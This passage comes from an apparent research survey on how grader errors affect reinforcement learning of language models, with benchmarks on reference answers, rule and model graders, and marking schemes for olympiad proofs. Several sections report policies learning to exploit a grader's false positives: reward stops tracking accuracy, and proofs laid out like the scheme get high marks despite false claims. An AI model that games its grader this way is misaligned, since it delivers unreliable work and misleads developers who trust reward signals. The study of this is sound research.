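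At a flip rate of 50%, where J is 0, the policy still reached a best score of about 0.60, up from 0.49 before training. This is consistent with the theory because the researchers had left intact a penalty for responses without a properly marked block of code, so the policy could still learn to format its answers.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test run with a language model. The grader received the policy's program and the tests, including the expected outputs, and had to predict, without running the program, whether it would pass each test. The grader therefore had reference answers, but it still had to trace what the program would do, which takes some programming skill.

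With Qwen3-30B-A3B as grader, which is larger than the policy, the policy's best score was 0.871. With Qwen3-4B, which is half the policy's size, the best score was 0.704, and it then fell to 0.652 while the grader's rewards kept rising. Both graders recognised more than 90% of correct outcomes, but more of the smaller grader's approvals were mistaken. The policy still improved on its starting score of 0.49 under the smaller grader, though some of the gain may again come from formatting. Each result comes from a single run, so the experiment is suggestive at best. It is still one of the few in which a smaller model with privileged information graded a larger one, and the information did not make up for the difference in size.

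Gupta and Joshi report that, in training experiments by Yan and colleagues, graders that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62. Rad's policy learned from a grader with a J of 0.3, so the mistakes of Yan's less accurate graders must have been more harmful than random ones.

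The distinction between random and systematic mistakes in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) explains this. A grader's mistakes are random if it is equally likely to misjudge every correct response, and equally likely to misjudge every incorrect one, whatever the question or the content of the response. Mistakes are systematic if they depend on some feature of the response, such as its format or a particular word. The error rates can then change during training, because the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. Systematic false positives are exploitable if the policy produces the feature that triggers them often enough for training to reinforce it.

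To compare them, the researchers took a rule that graded arithmetic perfectly and added faults to it. The rule had the answers but could not solve the problems itself. The models being trained had 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

- Moderate random mistakes delayed learning but hardly changed the final result.
- Systematic false negatives also caused delay, since the policies learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one policy switched to Chinese.
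- Exploitable false positives caused a plateau when the triggering habit was compatible with doing the sums properly. The grader soon accepted nearly everything, so the rewards no longer distinguished good work from bad.
- When the habit got in the way of doing the sums, performance collapsed, in some cases almost to zero.

The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict whether training would plateau or collapse. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at first. Using a perfect grader at every tenth step largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step.

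Models do not always learn to exploit a grader's systematic false positives. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters against a real test suite that accepts some wrong programs. In the main experiment, the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the policy finished only 0.20 points behind one trained on far more thorough tests. The models were already writing the same wrong programs before training, and the share of these programs did not grow over 400 steps. Short runs with small models can't rule out that a more capable policy would find and exploit a fault in the tests.

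### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for accepted errors to take over a policy's rewards. They use ordinary reward maximisation with a fixed grader and assume that it never rejects a correct response. Let $g_C$ be the direction in which the policy's weights would have to move to make correct responses more likely, and let $g_E$ and $g_R$ be the same for accepted errors and rejected responses. If $s$ is the share of accepted errors among all rewarded responses, that share grows whenever

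$$(g_E - g_C)\cdot(g_C - g_R) + s\,\lVert g_E - g_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if learning to write correct responses instead of rejected ones also moves the policy towards accepted errors. This might happen when a policy learns to write confident, well-organised solutions. The second term is never negative and grows with $s$, so accepted errors can lead to more accepted errors. This is a second reason to worry about false positives on hard tasks. In the example with 2% accuracy, $s$ starts at 72% with a false positive rate of 5% and at about 20% with a rate of 0.5%.

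The average reward keeps rising, so a developer watching it would see only progress. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record can reveal the errors, even if the record includes every prompt, response, verdict and weight update. Correct responses and accepted errors receive the same reward, so the record would be the same if every accepted response had been correct. Finding the errors requires a check from outside the record, such as marking a sample of accepted responses more carefully. Zhou's hidden anchor was a check of this kind.

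### How far the evidence reaches

After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of mistakes a grader makes matters more than how often it makes them. Random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy can't exploit either erode accuracy gradually or do limited harm. This accounts for some apparent contradictions in the literature. Plesner's policy tolerated frequent random flips, but a wrong reference answer repeats the same error every time it is used. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), wrong reference answers drawn from a model's own mistakes lowered the policy's score by about 8 to 10 points.

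The classification is better supported than any particular threshold. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several of the main results rest on one run or one pairing of policy and grader. Other models can behave differently. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points with random flips on 40% of questions, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

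Some of the apparent tolerance for grading errors may come from what Qwen models learned before the experiments began. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers still dispute the cause of the gains, but a model that has already seen the test can appear to learn from almost any grader. The survey also found no training studies on grading errors in long tasks that AI agents carry out with tools.

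## Reference answers: comparing instead of solving

A grader that has the reference answer can still get the comparison wrong, and the kind of mistake it makes depends on how it compares. In the falling-ball example, the reference is 19.8 m/s. A response might use the numbers 20, 9.8 and 392 and then end with "so it lands at about 71 km/h". The grader has to pick out the final answer, convert it to m/s, and decide whether it agrees with the reference.

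### From response to verdict

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write these steps as a formula:

$$E(q, r, a_{\text{ref}}) = \psi\big(\varepsilon(q, r),\; a_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r$ the response and $a_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. The function $\varepsilon$ collects the candidate answers in the response and returns the one that best fits the question. The function $\psi$ normalises that answer and the reference, then returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For a mathematical expression, normalising means fixing small typing errors, using one notation, simplifying the algebra and making the units consistent. For symbols, it means treating "alpha" and "α" as the same. For answers in words, $\psi$ scores how similar the two texts are and accepts the answer if the score is above a threshold.

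In the example, $\varepsilon$ returns 71 km/h, which converts to 19.7 m/s. A strict rule rejects the policy's answer because it is rounded, while a rule that allows an error of half a per cent accepts it. Tolerances also let in wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found one checking program that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

Training set-ups often simplify extraction by telling the policy to put its final answer in a marked box. But Gupta and Joshi report that developers of the open model Tülu 3 found that the extraction method alone could shift scores on the MATH competition problems by up to 10 points.

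The simplest way to compare a response with the reference is a string rule, which checks whether the characters match and so rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. A symbolic checker, such as the widely used program math-verify, parses both answers as mathematics and accepts 0.5 because the difference is zero. A language model can also make the comparison by reading the question, the reference and the response, and giving a verdict.

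### Why rules reject correct answers

Symbolic checkers fail when they can't parse one of the two answers correctly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from math-verify. It rejected −4in when the reference was −4ni, because the symbols were in a different order and the reference set the i in a different typeface. It also failed when the reference opened with the words "The generating function is" and the policy had called a variable m instead of n.

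In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general-science questions. The share they recognise also depends heavily on their settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals.

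*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on a training dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses that contained a properly marked answer. Two larger language models then compared the rejected answers with the references. Both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and a hand check of 200 found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by notation, such as writing an interval instead of an inequality.

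The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, not the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected. Of the model's roughly one million responses, at most about 775,000 were accepted, so the false negative rate was at least about 10%. Another study found a similar rate, 10.4%, for a rule on MATH-500.

Mistakes of this kind slow training. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems. Early on, the checker found no correct response for half of the problems, though only 35% actually had none. The policy had solved the other 15% of problems at least once but learned nothing from them. The researchers had picked problems with low measured pass rates, which may have favoured those whose correct answers the checker wrongly rejects, so the effect could be smaller on an ordinary mix.

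Rules sometimes accept wrong answers too, especially complicated ones. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about an equation, matrix or similar object, and asked people to settle them. Math-verify was right in 10. Based on the published precision and recall, it had accepted 93 answers, 88 of them wrongly. The researchers deliberately drew equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so the sample can't show which mistake is more common, but it suggests that the 99% figure may not hold for answers more complex than a number.

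### Why model graders tend to accept

Language models handle unusual notation much better than rules do, but they accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's index is 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model.

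A rule-based grader rejects any answer it can't match. A language model always gives a verdict, and confident working that ends close to the reference may lead it to accept a wrong answer. For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 5,000 labelled samples and record why graders went wrong. Models repeatedly penalised conceptual errors too lightly when the response was fluent. Graders also missed what the question asked for. If the task is to simplify 6/8 and the reference is 3/4, the response "6/8" is mathematically equal to the reference but still wrong. A symbolic checker would also accept it.

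Model graders also reject some correct answers. According to Yan and colleagues, this often happens when the policy lists several values in a different order from the reference, or leaves an expression unsimplified when the question allows it. Model graders can also accept an empty response, even when they have a reference.

### How much ability a comparison takes

VerifyBench, a test set by Yan and colleagues, gives the clearest picture of how much a reference helps graders of different abilities. It contains 1,000 questions from 41 sources, with answers evenly divided among numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice options and short texts. Each question comes with one correct and one wrong response, taken from the output of 22 models, and at least two people checked every label. A grader that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

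VerifyBench-Hard is a harder set of 1,000 responses. To build it, the researchers had five strong models grade about 1.45 million responses and took cases where the models split three to two. People then labelled these cases and found 709 of the 1,000 responses wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%.

| Grader | VerifyBench, with reference | VerifyBench, without reference | VerifyBench-Hard, with reference |
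|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 44.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 55.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.1% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | – | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | – | 87.9% |
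| math-verify (rule) | 67.0% | – | 76.0% |

With the reference answer, Qwen3-4B graded more accurately than Qwen3-235B did without it, although the larger model has almost 60 times as many parameters. Youden's index, which on a balanced set is twice the accuracy minus one, was 0.84 for the small model with the answer and 0.60 for the large one without it. This comparison is the strongest evidence in favour of reference answers.

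A reference answer helps only a grader that can use it. It added 9 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and nothing for Llama-3.2-1B, which scored below 50% with or without it. To compare answers, a grader has to follow instructions, find the final answer in a long response and know that two notations can mean the same thing. The 1-billion-parameter model evidently can't do all of this, and its low score suggests that it often failed to give a usable verdict.

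Size is a poor guide to whether a model is good enough to grade. Qwen3-1.7B did better than Llama-3.1-8B, which is almost five times as large, and nearly matched Llama-3.3-70B. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy passes 90% somewhere between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then levels off. Accuracy also depends on the kind of answer. GPT-4o judged 96.8% of multiple-choice answers correctly but only 78.1% of equations. Math-verify, a tool made for mathematics, scored 85.6% on numbers but only 51.6% on short texts, which is barely better than rejecting every answer.

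The weak graders do much worse on VerifyBench-Hard. Llama-3.1-8B misjudged 568 of the 1,000 cases. Even if those included all 291 correct responses, it would still have failed to reject 277 of the 709 wrong ones (39%). Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o scored only a point or two higher than a grader that rejects everything.

Part of this collapse comes from how the researchers chose the cases. They kept only cases that at least two of five models got wrong, so those five could hardly average more than 60%, and in the published results they averaged 60.6%. The five include Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, whose scores are therefore too low. Qwen3-4B, GPT-4o and the small Llama models were not used for selection, but they too were tested only on cases that divide good graders. Such cases are a tiny fraction of the responses graded in training. They matter because a policy could learn to exploit a grader's mistakes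 on them, and if it does, it will produce more of them.

### Small models trained only to compare

A developer can also train a small model to compare answers. Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 models on 24 test sets and had GPT-4o and people label them. They then created more examples by writing three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference, replacing option letters with numerals, and using more than 1,000 variations on sentences like "The answer is B". The resulting xVerify models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all scored above 95% on the researchers' own test sets.

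The smallest xVerify model, which has half a billion parameters, scored 82.5% on VerifyBench. That is well below 95% but about the same as Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. On VerifyBench-Hard it scored 78.1%, higher than GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier in versions with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They started with more than 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three ordinary models agreed, so the training concentrated on difficult comparisons. They also taught it to recognise responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. On their own test set, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 85.0%, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1 and 79.8% for the smallest xVerify model.

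Special training helps less on ordinary comparisons than you would expect from these numbers. CompassVerifier-7B scored 91.8% on VerifyBench, slightly less than Qwen3-4B, a smaller model without special training. CompassVerifier-7B did better on the hard cases, scoring 85.9% to Qwen3-4B's 72.4%. Trained graders can also be brittle. When Liu and colleagues gave the xVerify models a differently worded grading prompt, the models did not follow it at all.

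A third design combines a rule with a model. The TinyV system of Xu and colleagues first runs a rule-based checker and accepts every response that the checker accepts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then rechecks only the responses the rule rejects, because the rule's rejections are often wrong while its acceptances are nearly always right.

The arithmetic is less favourable than it looks. Suppose the rule accepts no wrong responses and rejects 10.4% of correct ones, as on MATH-500. Let $f$ be the share of wrong responses that the model accepts, and $g$ the share of the rule's mistaken rejections that the model fails to repair. Then

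$$J_{\text{rule}} = 1 - 0.104 = 0.896, \qquad J_{\text{hybrid}} = 1 - f - 0.104\,g$$

Using the language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones in the hybrid would lower the index from 0.896 to 0.647. With the same $g$, the hybrid beats the rule only if the model accepts fewer than about 9% of wrong responses. If it accepts 5%, the index rises to 0.933. On problems that the policy rarely solves, the limit is even lower, because most of the responses that the rule passes to the model are wrong.

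The key number for TinyV is therefore its false positive rate, which Gupta and Joshi point out is unreported. The training results suggest that it was low enough. Combining the rule with TinyV improved the policies by 2.6 to 2.8 points over the rule alone and made each training step 6% slower. TinyV is much smaller than the policies, which had 7 billion parameters.

Other gains from better comparison have also been modest. In the studies Gupta and Joshi review, xVerify graded far more accurately than math-verify, but training with it raised the policy's score by only 0.8 points more; another hybrid raised the score by 2.3 points but lengthened training by 25.7%. In one experiment, the policy learned to exploit a language model trained to compare answers, and after about 450 steps the policy's reward no longer tracked its real accuracy. The rule-based grader never failed this way, but the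 policy trained with it ended with a lower score than it could have reached.

### What laboratories use, and what happens in training

DeepSeek used rules to grade answers when training R1, while ByteDance used a model to grade them when training Seed1.5-Thinking. Yan and colleagues describe using a model as a way to get more precise rewards. At Meta, Aggarwal and colleagues also chose a language model after comparing three graders on the same policy.

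The model being trained was Qwen3-4B-Base. One training set had mostly numerical answers, and the other had only complex ones, such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. The scores are averages over several mathematics and science tests.

| Grader | After training on mostly numerical answers | After training on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| math-verify (rule) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
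| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

When the answers were numerical, a grader less than half the size of the policy did almost as well as a far more capable one. With complex answers, training with the same small grader left the policy worse than it was before, even though the grader had agreed with people on 82.7% of the 168 disputed cases.

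GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage on the complex problems because it had also written their reference answers, by taking the majority of eight attempts. Qwen3-4B may well have been good enough to grade during training, since it agreed with people on 92.3% of the disputed cases, close to GPT-OSS-120B's 95.2%, but the researchers did not train a policy with it as grader.

In training experiments by Yan and colleagues, only the more accurate graders improved the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Two of these graders were language models, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, and both were larger than the policy. The experiments therefore do not show a weak comparer training a stronger model.

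### When the grader disagrees with the reference

Everything so far assumes that a grader with a reference uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. Thirteen language models received questions from four sets of factual questions, each with a reference and a response, and were told to judge the response by the reference. Some wrong references were random answers of the same type, such as "Bing Russell" instead of "Shere Khan" for a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Others were plausible mistakes. Some responses matched the original reference, and others matched the wrong one.

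Many graders failed at this simple comparison. On science questions with randomly replaced reference answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It accepted only 14% of the responses that matched the reference, and it rejected most responses that gave the true answer because they did not match the reference. Qwen2.5-72B instead accepted 77% of the responses that contradicted the reference and 47% of those that agreed with it.

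Larger versions of Qwen2.5 lost more accuracy on the same questions. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 42 points, the 32-billion version 49 and the 72-billion version 58. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. Models trained to reason at length mostly lost less. GPT-5 lost 2 points and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 14, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B still lost 40.

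Plausible replacements did much less damage, and so did replacements on questions about facts that change quickly. Lee and colleagues conclude that graders overrule a reference when it conflicts with something they know well. This is less of a problem for training, because a weak grader needs its reference most when the reference is right and the grader's own answer is wrong. The researchers tested that case with questions that a grader had answered differently from the original reference. The grader was nearly as accurate with that reference as with its own answer as the reference. Krumdick and colleagues had found much the same with GPT-4o, which graded well with an expert's reference even on finance questions that it had got wrong.

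*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found graders that followed the reference even when it was wrong. The paper studied AI agents that operate other software by issuing commands called tool calls, such as a request to book a rental car by its ID number. A grader has to decide whether each value in the command is right. The seven graders tested were much less likely to accept a correct value when the text they were given didn't state it, for example because the search result containing the ID had been cut off for length. Ma and colleagues call this the derivation gap.

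Missing information explains only part of the gap. Graders accepted correct default values that the user had not mentioned 14 to 51 points less often than values that appeared in the conversation, even though they could read the defaults in the tool's description. When the researchers hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value in view, all four graders in that test preferred the wrong one, and their AUC fell from above 0.91 to below 0.50.

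To fix this, a separate model wrote a reference. It read the whole history, without seeing the value the agent had proposed, and noted what the value should be and why. With this note, the AUC in the same test rose to at least 0.98. When the researchers put a wrong value in the note, graders on two of the three test sets accepted correct values less often, by 15 to 57 points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points. The researchers did not train a policy on these verdicts, and the note differs from privileged information because a model wrote it at the time of grading.

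The two studies are consistent if graders follow a reference unless they have strong knowledge of the answer themselves. A language model can name Mowgli's enemy without a reference, but not the ID number of a rental car. Most of the answers that matter in training a strong policy are more like the ID number, in that the grader can't work them out and is therefore likely to follow the reference.

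Whether a grader should follow the reference depends on which is more reliable. Suppose the reference is right on 95% of problems and the grader's own answer on 60%, with independent mistakes. The reference alone is right on 38% of problems, and the grader alone on 3%. A grader that overruled the reference whenever they disagreed would therefore introduce about 13 errors for each one it corrected. If the grader were right 99% of the time, overruling the reference would help, because the grader alone would be right on about 5% of problems and the reference alone on about 1%.

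A grader weaker than its policy is normally less reliable than the reference, so it should follow the reference, even though its grades will then repeat any errors in it. When a strong grader disagrees with the reference, the disagreement is useful, but it makes more sense to send the problem to someone who can check the reference than to let the grader go against its instructions. Ma and colleagues similarly recommend that a person, or a check that doesn't rely on the grader, should decide high-stakes cases.

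### Rewards without a grader

Training can also use a reference answer without comparing it to the policy's own answer. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability that it would write the reference answer next. The policy doesn't see the reference while it reasons, so it earns a high reward only if its reasoning makes the reference a likely conclusion.

Gupta and Joshi describe two such methods. VeriFree uses the probability of the whole reference answer. If there is only one correct way to write the answer, the average reward is the same as with an exact-match rule. Let $z$ be the policy's reasoning, $y$ the answer it goes on to write, $y^*$ the reference and $\pi$ the policy's probabilities. Then

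$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(y = y^*) \mid z\big] = \pi(y^* \mid z)$$

If the policy would write "19.8 m/s" 60% of the time after a certain piece of reasoning, an exact-match rule gives a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree always gives 0.6. VeriFree's reward therefore doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to write.

The method also shares the weakness of the exact-match rule. Suppose the reference is "19.8 m/s" and the policy would write that half the time and "√392 m/s" 40% of the time. The policy is right in 90% of cases but earns only 0.5. Adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly. So the method avoids the false positives of a model grader but has the false negatives of a string rule.

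RLPR's reward is the average probability of the tokens in the reference answer instead of the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as answers get longer. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.35, but the average is still 0.9. On general questions, this reward separated right from wrong responses with an AUC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.69 for a model grader and 0.61 for a rule-based one. Rewards of this kind still give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference. Published scores for the same method also vary with the grader used to evaluate the trained model.

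## Worked solutions and marking schemes for mathematical proofs

One problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was to find all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The answer is a = b = 1. A model can guess this by trying a few small numbers, and a grader that compares final answers would give the guess full marks, although nearly all the work is in proving that no other pair qualifies. Many other problems require only a proof and have no final answer to compare.

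A proof assistant such as Lean can check a formal proof, but automatic translation of ordinary written proofs into a formal language is still unreliable (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*). Researchers therefore have a language model grade written proofs using a complete correct proof (a reference solution), a marking scheme that lists what earns points, or both.

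### What a marking scheme contains

Olympiad graders mark each problem from 0 to 7. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives the marking scheme for a problem about a sequence that starts at 1, where each later term is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a fixed whole number c. With c = 2, the sequence begins 1, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats for every c.

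The usual proof uses the fact that a number m has at most m/2 + 1 divisors. A very large term is therefore always followed by a smaller one, so the sequence can't grow without limit. It can take only finitely many values, so one of them must come up twice. Each term determines the next, so the terms after the second appearance repeat those after the first.

| Part of the scheme | What the grader looks for | Effect on the score |
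|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A bound on the number of divisors | 1 point |
| Checkpoint | A proof that the sequence stays below some limit | 4 points |
| Checkpoint | The reason a value must come up twice, and why the sequence then repeats | 2 points |
| Zero-credit item | The claim that the sequence is bounded just because a number has fewer divisors than its size | No points |
| Deduction | Use of a bound of √m divisors for every m, which is false for small m | −1 |
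| Deduction | No explanation of why a value must come up twice | At most 5 in total |

The zero-credit item describes a tempting mistake. The claim it relies on allows a number to have only slightly fewer divisors than its size, in which case adding c could make the next term larger. With the scheme, a grader only has to recognise this argument instead of finding the flaw itself. But its task is still harder than comparing 71 km/h with 19.8 m/s, because it has to decide whether the policy has really proved each checkpoint.

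### How much each kind of help is worth

Ma and colleagues (not the Ma who studied tool calls) measured the value of worked solutions and marking schemes. They had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write proofs for 145 problems from six competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts used them to mark the 435 proofs. Language models then marked the same proofs. The table shows how far, on average, the models' scores were from the experts'.

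| Grader | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.63 | 1.86 | 1.35 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.95 | 3.19 | 3.19 | 3.21 |

The experts' average score was about 2.4, so a grader that gave every proof 0 would have been off by about 2.4 points on average. Without help, four of these seven models did worse than that.

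The scheme helped much more than the reference solution. For every grader except o3, adding the reference solution to the scheme slightly increased the error, though most of these differences are within the margin of error. Llama-3.1-70B did worse than a grader that always gives 0, whichever of these it was given.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence here on weak graders because it was the weakest of the three proof writers, averaging about 1.8 points to o3's 2.9. With the scheme, it graded more accurately than o3 did without help. With both the scheme and a worked solution, it was off by 1.18 points on o3's proofs and by 1.50 on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given both, overscored its own proofs by 1.42 points on average, while its scores for o3's proofs were almost unbiased. A scheme therefore doesn't remove the mistakes that a grader shares with the policy.

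Some of the improvement in the table would make no difference in training, because GRPO cancels out generosity that is the same for every proof. The grader needs to put the proofs for each problem in the right order. Kendall's tau measures this, with 1 for an identical ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. Giving o3 both documents raised its tau only from 0.44 to 0.50. Giving DeepSeek-R1 the marking scheme raised its tau from 0.10 to 0.45, so most of the weaker grader's ability to rank proofs came from the scheme.

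Without help, o3 over-scored weak proofs, which experts had given 0 to 2 points, by 1.7 points on average, but it gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did with both documents. The over-scoring was also linked to what o3 could solve, and averaged 1.4 points on problems where its own proofs scored 2 or less. In one case, o3 gave 7 points to a proof it called essentially correct. With both documents, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

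The graders' accuracy in the last two columns is partly due to their using the same marking schemes as the experts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new schemes from the same instructions, o3's error with both the reference solution and a scheme rose from 0.96 to 1.16. With schemes written by o3, it rose to 1.20. Both errors are still lower than o3's 1.33 with the reference solution alone.

The best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 scores, each made with both the worked solution and the marking scheme. Its error was 0.93. Ma and colleagues also had it choose the best of 16 proofs written by o3, which also did the grading. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the experts' choices and 2.48 for the choices of a grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect.

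ProofGrader sometimes gave high scores to proofs that were laid out like the marking scheme, with the expected sections and lemmas, but whose central claim was false. This is worrying for training because a policy could learn to produce that layout. Ma and colleagues did not train a policy with ProofGrader, so they could not see whether this would happen.

### Partial credit and outright errors

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *RefGrader*, where Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs by 12 models, including itself. The average error was 2.32 points without help and 2.27 with a reference solution. When the grader also wrote a marking scheme from the reference solution, the error fell to 1.49, and a better kind of scheme lowered it to 1.26. Even without help, the grader could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well, but it was weaker at judging how far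 an incomplete proof had got.

This may explain why neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme significantly improved verdicts in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), where graders only had to call a proof right or wrong. (The two Mahdavis are different people.)

GPT-5 also judged 48 proofs of two very hard problems, written by the weaker model GPT-OSS. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7, and giving it a reference solution did not fix this. A false positive rate of about 15% is far too high for problems that a policy rarely solves. So a reference solution doesn't guarantee reliable grading, even when the grader is the stronger model.

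Small models may be unable to use a reference solution and marking scheme. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, put deliberate errors into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Two experts reached 0.76, while the models stayed below 0.70 with both documents and reached at most 0.53 without them. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without the documents, because they often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

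In that study, training Qwen3.5-9B on artificially flawed proofs raised its agreement from 0.02 to 0.35. The MABGrader method has the model write a justification for each of the eight possible scores and then repeatedly judge which is fairest. With both documents, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's agreement from 0.41 to 0.57, but did no better than the best ordinary method for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Training a small model on scheme-based grades

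Qu and colleagues used marking schemes to train Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, with the larger GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. Gemini 3 Pro, which is stronger than both, wrote schemes for about 5,000 olympiad problems. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and the grader scored each proof from 0 to 7 against the scheme. These scores were the rewards for training with GRPO.

Qu and colleagues chose the grader by how well it scored proofs relative to other proofs for the same problem. GPT-OSS-20B did about as well as GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3 models of up to 120 billion active parameters could not apply the marking schemes reliably. Adding the reference solution slightly increased the grader's error, from 1.19 to 1.26, so the researchers left it out.

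Before reinforcement learning, the policy was trained on 7,500 proofs generated by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters. The table shows average scores as percentages. Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof tests, and the third test consists of problems with final answers.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
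| After studying the proofs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| Grader, GPT-OSS-20B | 38.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 |
| Author of the schemes, Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

The grader was much stronger than the original policy. By the time reinforcement learning began, the two were about equal on IMO-ProofBench, and the policy was behind on the other two tests. By the end, the policy led its grader by about 6 points on each of those two tests. This is one of the few experiments in which a policy overtakes the language model that grades it.

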